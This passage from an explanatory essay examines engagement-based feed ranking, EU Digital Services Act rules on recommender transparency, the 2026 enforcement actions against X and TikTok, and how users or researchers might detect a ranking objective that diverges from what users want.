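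But the feed became less hostile only in a one-sided way. It had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on her own side, but about as many attacks on her opponents as before. A platform that ranked posts this way might therefore show people more of what they already believe.

When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack the other side, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. This rule adds a goal that the researchers chose and users had not asked for. Someone has to decide whether a feed should serve only its reader or also the people her side argues with, and showing users the ranking weights can't settle that.

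The test also drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform could draw on far more, including civil posts from the other side, which were rare in this sample. But platforms have few stated preferences to use, because users seldom answer surveys or press feedback buttons.

### What EU law requires platforms to disclose and offer

Article 27 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the interface where the ranked items appear.

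The article doesn't require platforms to publish numerical weights. The platform in the two-post example could write that it considers clicks, replies and viewing time, and that replies count most because they show strong interest. A user would then know that replies matter, but not whether their weight was 10 or 5, so she couldn't calculate either post's score.

Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A platform could comply by showing posts in chronological order, but it could also rank them by total replies from all users, which requires no profile of the reader. The angry post could still come first under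 that ranking, because Article 38 doesn't require an option that ignores engagement.

Few people seem to choose a non-personalised feed. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian news report based on Politico's coverage, quotes an EU official's figure of 0.2% for TikTok users. The rest may prefer the personalised feed or not know there is an alternative. Some may want recommendations that fit their interests but don't depend on how long they watch, which neither feed offers.

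Regulators have more access than users. The law firm Freshfields notes that regulators can ask very large platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms, and that independent auditors assess whether the platforms' measures against risks are adequate.

### Enforcement up to November 2026

The best-known actions under the Act have relied on other articles. The first fine on a very large platform was €120 million for X, over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). Preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, and against Facebook and Instagram in July, were about addictive design, including autoplay and endless scrolling.

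On 6 November 2026, the European Commission addressed the ranking itself in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, with a preliminary finding that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about topics such as sadness or body image. The case concerns TikTok's duties to assess and reduce risks, which are separate from Articles 27 and 38. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

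According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's complaint about user control is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on those requests, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

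Removing one signal may not be enough. In the two-post example, setting the weight for viewing time to zero would still leave the angry post ahead, by 0.90 to 0.40, because the weight for replies is so high. The request for regular tests is therefore at least as important as the one to drop viewing time.

TikTok says the Commission's statements are inaccurate and misrepresent how its platform works. The findings are not final, and the company can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

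### Could a user notice the gap?

Neither Mozilla nor Milli and colleagues tested whether people can detect gaming. Mozilla's volunteers knew which videos they didn't want, but they didn't see the ranking objective. Milli and colleagues' participants judged tweets without knowing which ranking had picked them. That was the right way to measure the gap, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed it. Instagram's announcement describes what its topic tool does but gives no measurements of its effects.

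A user would have trouble spotting a gap of this size from her own feed. Suppose she rated political tweets from both rankings, and her ratings varied as much as those in the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.18 standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, she would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.18² ≈ 480

tweets from each ranking. Milli and colleagues could detect the difference because they combined ratings from hundreds of people. A platform could do the same by regularly asking a random sample of users whether they wanted the posts they saw, and publishing the average beside the engagement figures. If engagement rose while the ratings fell, users would have a reason to suspect the objective.

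Letting users adjust the weights could also help. People understood a university admissions score better when they could experiment with it, and a user who moved the reply weight from 10 to 2 would see at once which posts had depended on it. But publishing the exact weights would make the objective easier to game, because people who write posts would see them too. If they knew that a reply counted ten times as much as a click, they could write posts to provoke replies.

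Researchers could test the benefit directly with a feed whose weights they control. In some sessions, they would raise the weight on replies enough to bring in posts that users had earlier said they didn't want. They would then compare detections and false alarms between users who could see the weights and users who couldn't.
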